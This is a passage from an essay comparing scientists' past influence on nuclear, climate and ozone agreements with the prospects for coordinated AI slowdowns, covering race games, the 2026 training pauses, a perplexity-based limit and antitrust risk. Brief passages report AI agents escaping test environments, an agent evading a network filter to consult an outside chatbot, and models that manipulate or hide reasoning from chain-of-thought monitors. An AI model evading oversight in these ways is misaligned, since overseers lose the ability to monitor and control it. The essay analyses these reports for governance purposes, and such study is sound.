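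A ban on nuclear tests was one of their main subjects, and governments were already asking scientists about it. In July 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to study how countries could detect secret tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) summarises what they agreed. Other countries could fairly easily detect explosions in the air, from their sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and explosions in the sea, from sound that travels a long way through water. They could detect a deep underground test only from the shaking of the ground, which resembles a small earthquake.

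The experts discussed a network of 160 to 170 land stations. For earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb, the network would have identified about 90 per cent as earthquakes. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet experts estimated 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. Both had the same seismology, but the Soviet government wanted few foreign inspectors and the American government wanted many.

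Scientists at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed placing sealed automatic recorders, known as black boxes, on each country's territory to reduce the need for inspection visits. That December Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and neither side would move further. The treaty they signed in August 1963 therefore banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

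Oppenheimer said in 1965 that Pugwash had "an essential part to play" in the treaty. Khrushchev offered black boxes three months after the scientists proposed them, which is good evidence that their ideas reached him. But the treaty included no black boxes, so the offer is weak evidence that those ideas produced it. The experts of 1958 are more likely to have shaped the treaty, because it banned roughly the tests they had said were easy to detect and did not ban the others.

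Other causes look at least as important in explaining why the two leaders signed at all. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both of them, and voters in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout. Scientists deserve some credit for that worry. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling took to the United Nations a petition against testing that more than 9,000 scientists had signed.

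### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

Pugwash may have done more for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defences against each other's missiles. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Each would also fear that an opponent with a good shield might strike first.

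American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller study group from 1964. Most of the Soviet participants disagreed at first. So did their prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who told President Johnson in June 1967 that missile defences save lives. His government agreed to talks in 1968, and in 1972 it signed a treaty that allowed each side only two small defended areas.

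In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista draws on Soviet archives and interviews and credits the scientists with a real part in the change. He found that Soviet scientists had trouble reaching the few people who made decisions, but when they succeeded, their ideas could become policy quickly. American scientists could reach politicians easily, but so could their opponents. Adler, who studied American arms control specialists, likewise traces the idea from them to Washington and then to Moscow.

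Sceptics point first to power. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a missile defence system, and members of Nixon's government believed that this gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Soviet leaders also knew that the Americans were ahead in the technology and that their own system around Moscow was expensive. But competition could have made the Soviet Union want limits on defences, and scientists could also have given it a respectable reason to accept them. It's hard to see how a historian could work out exactly how much each contributed.

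Another criticism is that the meetings were not really free. In 1980 the US House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates used Pugwash for propaganda. Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, later admitted that a few Soviet participants "were obviously sent to push the party line", but said that most were genuine scientists. The Soviet government chose who could travel, which discouraged frankness but also meant that those who came had access to officials at home. Without that access, the conferences would have mattered much less.

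### The Group of Scientific Experts

The best-documented success is also the least known. The Geneva network of 1958 was never built, but by the late 1960s seismology had improved enough for seismologists to monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Governments still did not agree to ban the tests. After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, concluded that occasional meetings would never achieve anything and that a permanent group with instructions from governments was needed.

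The UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. It included specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and neutral countries. Console was a member for Italy. The group's job was to design a system for detecting and identifying earthquakes and explosions anywhere in the world. The governments would decide whether to ban nuclear tests.

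They worked out a system in which each station would routinely send a few measurements of every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength. Other countries could ask for the full recording if an event looked suspicious. In the 1970s the short messages went by telex over the network that weather services used, and a full recording was far too large to send that way.

The group then tried out the system in three large tests:

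- **1984.** Stations exchanged mainly the short measurements.
- **1991.** They added full recordings over faster links. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the data.
- **1995 to 2000.** More than 50 countries helped to run stations and a single prototype data centre in Arlington, which issued daily bulletins covering 99,212 events in all.

Most of the events were natural earthquakes, so Soviet and American scientists could practise together for years without accusing anyone or revealing a weapon. Countries that were not members of the Conference on Disarmament could also join. A 1991 report to the conference lists Austria, Finland and Switzerland among those taking part at their own request.

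The third test was running while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), presented at a conference that January, drew lessons from the test for the monitoring system then under discussion. The treaty opened for signature that September. The treaty's organisation in Vienna took over the group's software, its network design and many of its people.

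The scientists therefore clearly shaped how the treaty would be checked, but it is much less clear whether they caused governments to sign it. The group worked for 20 years, and the nuclear powers kept testing for most of that time. Serious negotiations began only after the Cold War, when the leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted a ban. The group contributed by having a tested system ready, which probably saved the negotiators several years.

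This success is incomplete because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force. All 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not done so. The body in Vienna already monitors the world for nuclear tests, but it is still a preparatory commission, and NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists promoting signature and ratification among its main tasks.

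### Climate science and the IPCC

In 1980 and 1985 scientists met in Villach, Austria, to discuss signs that the climate was warming and that people were partly responsible. Their warnings led governments to set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay published by the OECD. The panel belongs to governments. Some of them, notably the US government, preferred this to an independent group of scientists whose conclusions they could not influence.

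Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but government delegates approve the short summaries line by line. A sentence stays only if no delegation still objects to it. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. In 1995 delegates argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible".

The procedure makes the summaries cautious and slow to produce, but governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence in negotiations after approving it. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, so it is reasonable to think the scientists helped get climate change onto the diplomatic agenda.

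Scientists have had much less effect on emissions. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, and forecasts of future warming have come down since the Paris agreement of 2015, partly because solar power became cheap. But governments have accepted the IPCC's findings for over 30 years without making cuts to match, and their disagreements have been mainly about who should pay.

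### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase them out completely.

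Haas gives an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and officials much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. The case is strong, because CFCs are invisible and seem harmless, and no government would have thought of banning them unless chemists had told it to. But scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed. The decisive measurements were made on flights over Antarctica that month and published later.

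Cost explains a good deal of the rest. A country gains from cutting a pollutant on its own if

*benefit to that country of its own cuts > cost to that country of making them*

The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth many times its cost to the United States, mainly because of the cancers avoided. The United States therefore had a reason to act even if others did not, unlike a country in the prisoner's dilemma. Most countries have believed that cutting carbon dioxide alone would cost them more than they gained, since nearly all of the benefit would go to other countries.

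The deal was easier to reach because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The rules therefore helped bring about the substitutes, though governments would have been slower to agree without the prospect of them. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

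### How far AI meets the conditions for agreement

The agreements that worked best met four conditions: they limited something measurable, such as explosions, missile sites or tonnes of a gas; each side could check on the other; the leaders wanted a deal; and they could afford it. The climate agreements have mostly not met the last condition, and the Baruch Plan met only the first.

Outsiders can count the chips and electricity that AI developers use, but governments fear what a model can do, which is harder to measure. Testers disagree about which tests matter. A treaty on compute would therefore limit dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Predicting future capabilities is even harder than measuring current ones. The OECD essay points out that climate scientists have large datasets and detailed models of the future, while AI researchers have no accepted method of long-range forecasting,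 and their estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or even centuries.

Verifying an AI agreement would be hard but may be possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. In one of them, Baker argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and researchers developed the methods in advance. Other researchers are more doubtful. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium, and nothing in nuclear history resembles a developer publishing a trained model that anybody can copy.

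The Group of Scientific Experts is a model for how AI scientists could begin before these arguments are settled. The group practised on earthquakes, which belonged to no country. Chinese and American AI scientists could practise on small training runs and open-weight models, checking whether each team could tell how much compute the other had used. They would not need a treaty to do this, and the results would be useful if their governments ever wanted one.

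The Chinese and US governments do not currently seem to want an agreement that limits AI development. Washington opposes international regulation and Beijing says that nobody can stop AI, though they have agreed to talk. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. No comparable situation has yet led China and the United States to see the same benefit in restraining AI.

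An agreement on AI would also require large sacrifices. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and frontier models, unlike CFCs, have no substitute. Scientists could change this more directly than they can change a president's mind. If somebody found a way to build equally useful models that were reliably safe, for a similar cost, governments could require it without asking anyone to give up much. Agreements on smaller matters, such as a shared register of containment failures, would already require little sacrifice.

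The biggest difficulty may be how long agreements take. The test ban came eight years after the Russell-Einstein manifesto, the missile defence treaty about eight years after scientists began arguing for it at Pugwash, and the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 20 years before there was a treaty to sign. Such delays would be acceptable if AI becomes dangerous slowly. The only one of these efforts that moved at a pace close to AI's was the Baruch Plan, which went from an idea to failure in a single year.

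### What the nuclear analogy gets wrong

Most of these cases concern nuclear weapons, and many scholars think the comparison with AI is misleading. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. The world had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima before anyone debated the Baruch Plan, while the Hugging Face breach worried many researchers but killed nobody.

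Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can certainly strike back after a nuclear attack, it gains little from more bombs, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. AI, however, has no obvious level at which more ability stops being useful. This difference weakens the missile defence treaty in particular as a precedent, because both governments could sign it without feeling they had given up anything they needed.

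Some of the differences favour agreement. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests were less directly opposed. The rivalry has sharpened since, but Chinese researchers can still read American papers on the day they appear, while Soviet physicists had no such access to reports from Los Alamos.

Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds. She says it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and warnings about what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable because governments once considered similar ones. She argues that none of this requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. That seems right for the concepts and the ambition, but only partly right for the warnings. A failure in 1946 is evidence about AI only if its cause is still present. Denaturing failed because of the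 physics of uranium, which has no bearing on AI. Moscow objected to a plan that would have left its rival ahead, and governments probably still reason that way. Beijing would probably object to Belfield's American-led project for the same reason.

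## Whether commercial competition leaves scientists any influence

Governments owned the early nuclear laboratories, so a physicist who persuaded a president could change their work. Companies now own nearly all the laboratories that build frontier AI models. Their managers answer to investors and customers, and each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops. Scientists who want a slowdown have to work against that pressure, often from inside the companies.

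### What the companies own

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about 410 billion dollars on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 77 per cent more in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this money goes to chips and data centres.

Most of the best-known models also come from companies. Stanford University's *AI Index*, a yearly collection of statistics, credits industry with nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023, and more than 90 per cent in 2025. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and a large, expensive model is more likely to qualify than a small one from a university, so these figures are a better measure of the frontier than of AI research as a whole.

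Young researchers have increasingly gone to industry, where the computing power is. In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and universities in almost equal numbers. By 2022, about 71 per cent went to industry and 20 per cent to universities, according to the 2024 AI Index. This shift weakens universities, but it also puts many trained scientists inside the companies where decisions about AI are made.

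Companies have become more secretive about how they build models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Companies still publish a good deal about safety, including test results for major new models and accounts of some incidents. Outside scientists can therefore read a company's test results for a model, but they usually can't repeat the work that produced the model.

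### Public compute in the United States and Europe

Scientists who do not want to depend on a company can apply for time on a public computer. The two largest Western programmes are the US National AI Research Resource, which has operated as a pilot since January 2024, and the European Union's AI Factories.

| | US pilot | EU AI Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The National Science Foundation, with other agencies and companies | EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body |
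| What it offers | Time on existing public machines, plus cloud credits and model access from companies | 19 sites chosen by October 2025, with new, upgraded or remote supercomputers |
| Who can apply | US-based researchers and teachers, and some small firms with federal grants | Mainly start-ups and small companies, with separate calls for scientists, in the EU and associated countries |
| How much they get | Depends on a short project proposal | Up to 5,000 chip-hours in the smallest tier, up to 50,000 in the middle one, more in the largest |

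Europe has the bigger single machine. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 superchips, while the design for Horizon, a new supercomputer in Texas for American academics, includes about 4,000 newer Nvidia chips. The American pilot also relies more on donations. Nvidia and Microsoft together promised it computing and support worth about 50 million dollars, so some of the researchers it serves study AI with help from companies that sell AI products.

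Garrido-Merchán counts both programmes as pooled public compute, but places frontier compute among the hardest resources to hold in common. Unlike a dataset, which can be copied, a chip-hour that one team uses is unavailable to anyone else.

The middle European tier is enough to run 64 chips for a month, which would let a university group test an open-weight model thoroughly but not train a frontier model. The training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations described earlier, with 30,000 chips working for 96 days, takes about 69 million chip-hours, nearly 1,400 times as much. Public compute therefore helps scientists check and criticise what companies build far more than it helps them build an alternative. Both programmes also choose applicants largely by where they work, which is a drawback for sharing AI resources across borders.

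### The race as a game between two companies

Companies face pressure similar to the race between governments, and a similar game can describe it. Suppose two companies each choose whether to restrain development or race. Each gets 3 points if both restrain and 1 if both race. A company that restrains alone gets 0 because its customers leave. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

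Suppose first that racing alone pays 4, because the winner takes most of the market:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so company A does better by racing whatever B does. Even if A had an inspector in every one of B's data centres and knew for certain that B had stopped, it could still prefer to race. Trust and verification are no use here on their own, but a penalty would help. If a regulator could take more than 1 point from any company that raced, A would do better by holding back, whatever B did.

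Now suppose that a company racing alone has a one in ten chance of an accident that costs it 20 points. That takes 2 points off the average reward, leaving 2 instead of 4:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A now wants to restrain itself if B does and to race if B races. If *p* is the chance that B restrains itself, restraint gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 3*p* is larger than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. Verification and trust matter a great deal here, because anything that convinces A that B has stopped can change A's choice.

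Restraint is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose company A benefits from restraint only if every rival joins in, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. With five rivals, the chance that all of them join in is 59 per cent, which is enough for A to hold back. With seven, it falls to 48 per cent, which is too low.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a reason to take the second table seriously. They list three dangers of a race between countries: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI they were racing to build. The last danger threatens the winner too. But a company, unlike a country, cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage an accident does to everybody else. Managers could therefore face the first table even when society faces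 the second.

The companies' own statements point to the second table. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic also thought that stopping alone would only change who was in front. But a company in the first table would have reason to say this too, since it would also want its rivals to slow down. These statements are therefore weaker evidence than actions companies take to their own disadvantage.

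### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of a related kind of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

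OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. This time it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

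These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money. But each followed trouble with agents that had escaped their test or training environments, and each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long. Neither made its pause conditional on a rival's, so they are not examples of the mutual restraint in the tables. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, published in August, says the aim is "not to stop progress" but to keep the company's ability to understand and secure its systems ahead of what they can do. In the same newsletter, the company celebrates the growth of its business, which by then served more than 2 million customers.

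Still, the pauses are evidence that accidents have become damaging enough to change a company's plans, which is the main difference between the two tables. The pauses did not hold OpenAI back for long. By 22 November it was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and of a better, unreleased model, though it may have done some of the training for these before the September pause.

### Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier"

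In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for something closer to mutual restraint. According to a summary by the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

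*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between major AI laboratories, with other forces still pushing for acceleration. The agreement was strongest on the least demanding step, embedding evaluators in companies. Evaluators can see what a company is doing, which raises *p*, but they don't slow it down. Nobody named a date, a model or a speed for the second step.

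Anthropic's position then became more awkward when it sold shares to the public in November. Its filing for investors said that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi quotes it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers have good reason to insist on such a sentence, because shareholders could sue over a plan that the company did not follow, but by including it Anthropic also tells shareholders that the essay does not commit the company to anything.

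A week after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI systems that autonomously create their successors, but he didn't say where the limits should be. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* sets his remark beside the filing's claim that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". That acceleration is a selling point to investors but part of the problem Amodei describes in his September essay.

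### Pachocki's case for slowing down

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further than his company had, arguing that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, by repeating a simple training step on a vast amount of compute. The results sometimes surprise the people who run the training. Developers lack a good theory of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so they depend on watching it.

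OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

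He concludes that no laboratory can responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He wants governments to make those standards widely mandatory, and auditors, public agencies or international bodies to enforce them. He admits there is a strong argument against slowing down, because defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other people's AI.

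The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the essay appeared alongside another post about the pace of OpenAI's automated research, three days after the company shipped GPT-6 Astra. The essay contains an even plainer example of the race. Pachocki says that OpenAI concentrates on AI that improves itself because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. Someone in either table who expected the others to race would talk the same way.

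### A common limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and then agree on a capability limit that nobody passes until some safety condition is met.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next, then over *n* tokens

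*log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n*

OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A lower score is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores for several stages. The third column is calculated from those scores, assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention.

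| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The jump in mathematical ability came with a small improvement in prediction, and nobody had known it would come at that point. Pachocki expects more surprises in the next range and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027. A limit on perplexity would apply before anyone knew which abilities models would gain by passing it.

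A limit based on perplexity partly solves a problem with the 2023 pause letter, whose limit developers could apply only after training a model. Perplexity is unusually predictable. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI says it forecast the model's score from smaller models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer could therefore estimate, before starting a large run, whether the model would cross the limit.

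The measure has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki himself lists four, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pre-training. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, small changes may hide large gains in ability.

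The omission of later improvements may be the worst of these problems. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During those years OpenAI's progress came mostly from teaching models to reason, which does not lower perplexity. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress. The limits would clearly need to use "other measurements" as well, as Pachocki says they should.

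Comparing different companies' models is more manageable. Models divide text into tokens of different lengths, and a long token is generally harder to guess than a short one, so scores per token can't be compared directly. Suppose one model scores 1.0 per token, where lower is better, and its tokens average four bytes (a byte is roughly one letter). Another scores 0.8 with tokens of three bytes. The first model predicts the same text slightly better, because it scores 0.25 per byte and the second scores about 0.27. Developers could report the score per byte on a common set of test data, but an independent party would have to keep the data secret, because a company could improve its score by training on them.

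The proposal gives much less detail about what would happen at the limit. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that it sets no first limit and no starting date. Pachocki's example of a safety condition is a successor to the present method of monitoring chains of thought. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he does not specify how good the new method must be or who would check it. Without those details, every company could declare the condition met as soon as it was ready to train its next model.

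### How rivals answered

Altman immediately backed the proposal, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published "in awhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The most useful response from another company came from Microsoft, whose AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, welcomed the initiative and published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. Most companies lack that access, and Suleyman called Microsoft's case special.

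Publishing a score is much easier than accepting a limit, and Microsoft's models trailed OpenAI's newest ones, so a shared limit would have given Microsoft room to catch up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind were more reserved, pointing out that a low score does not prove a model accurate.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures by late November. It has said that it prefers tests of what models can do, though thezvi complains that it has not named a specific alternative. American securities law may also have discouraged it from publishing. A company must be careful about new public statements for a period after it first sells shares, and Anthropic's period ran until 14 December. If it published the figures, investors might also ask why such an important number was missing from the filing.

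Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood by publishing its scores. That makes the proposal more credible than a speech would have been. It also shows what a senior scientist inside a company can achieve, since few people outside OpenAI could have obtained the scores. But he persuaded his own chief executive to disclose information and endorse a limit in principle, which falls short of persuading a competitor to stop.

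### Refusal, resignation and disclosure

Most company scientists have no such position, and their strongest leverage is refusing to work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The staff won because they were numerous, hard to replace and objecting to a fairly small contract. Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025.

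OpenAI's staff had even more effect in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so the staff would have lost little by leaving. A refusal to train the next model would be much harder to organise. More than a thousand people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they did not threaten such a refusal.

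Scientists' worry alone doesn't seem to change much. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that it may not be safe to release their newest internal models or to train more capable ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everybody. He evidently thinks he can do more good by staying, and he may be right.

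Jacob Coxon's resignation publicised his warning, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer worried employee. If the most alarmed people keep leaving, those who remain will object less. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and complained that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. Companies may fear losing a respected researcher to a competitor more than they fear the criticism.

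Scientists can have influence by disclosing what their company knows and outsiders don't. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. OpenAI had already released former staff from clauses that barred them from criticising the company, after journalists reported on the clauses. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it mainly covers people whose job involves managing such risks and gives them no general right to tell the press. Scientists at a publicly traded company also have to consider securities law before they publish an alarming result.

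Researchers at these companies have a financial reason to avoid all three. They often receive part of their pay in shares, so a slowdown that hurts the company also hurts them, and leaving early can mean giving up shares they have not yet earned.

Automation may matter more in the long run, because scientists can bargain only while the company needs their work, and agents are taking over more of it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. According to Fortune (2026), several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work.

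The companies still need their scientists. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and the company says that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. But if automation continues at close to its present rate, a threat by researchers to stop work will probably have more influence in 2026 than a few years later.

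### Whether companies may legally agree to slow down

Even companies willing to hold back might break the law by agreeing to do so together. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead, a specialist in competition law, warns that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

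The risk depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. They describe four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests how a court might see each:

| Version | Legal risk in the United States |
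|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies agree to pause under set conditions | High, because the agreement limits output |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | In between, since one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A law requires tests and pauses | Very low, because the companies are obeying the law |

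A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties would help a joint pause work by reassuring each company that its rivals had stopped. In court, they would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement. Pachocki wants developers to be "committed to not crossing" a common limit, so his plan would fall into the second row if companies agreed to it among themselves.

Companies could argue that they were protecting the public. American engineers tried this in a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978, defending a ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would make buildings less safe. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who weren't their customers. But a company's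 lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from individual states even if the federal government approved.

No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so the law does not clearly forbid one. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to say when they would judge a safety pause by its benefits and harms. He does not want a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. The White House accord would not provide an exemption. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval from federal officials could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by oil companies.

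In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argues that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". He wants the leading companies to agree on limits and ways to verify them, then take the agreement to governments in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and elsewhere. The companies would take a legal risk if they started following the agreement before any government had adopted it. They would be safer if they first asked jointly for a law and waited for it to bind them, because American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together. A law could also supply the penalty needed in the first table. Company scientists can help by working out where the limit should be and how to measure it, as Pachocki has begun to do, but their employers would still be free to race until the law came into force.

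## Whether rival states can share AI research safely

A law that slowed down American AI companies would not bind Chinese ones. Each government would want to check on the other, and scientists from both countries would probably have to develop the methods for doing so together. But rivals have good reason to hesitate over joint research, because work that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, and researchers can give away secrets to their foreign colleagues.

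Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that also has commercial value. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, which is a safety goal, but it also helped turn clumsy text predictors into products like ChatGPT. Sharing it with a rival for safety reasons would also have given away a large commercial advantage.

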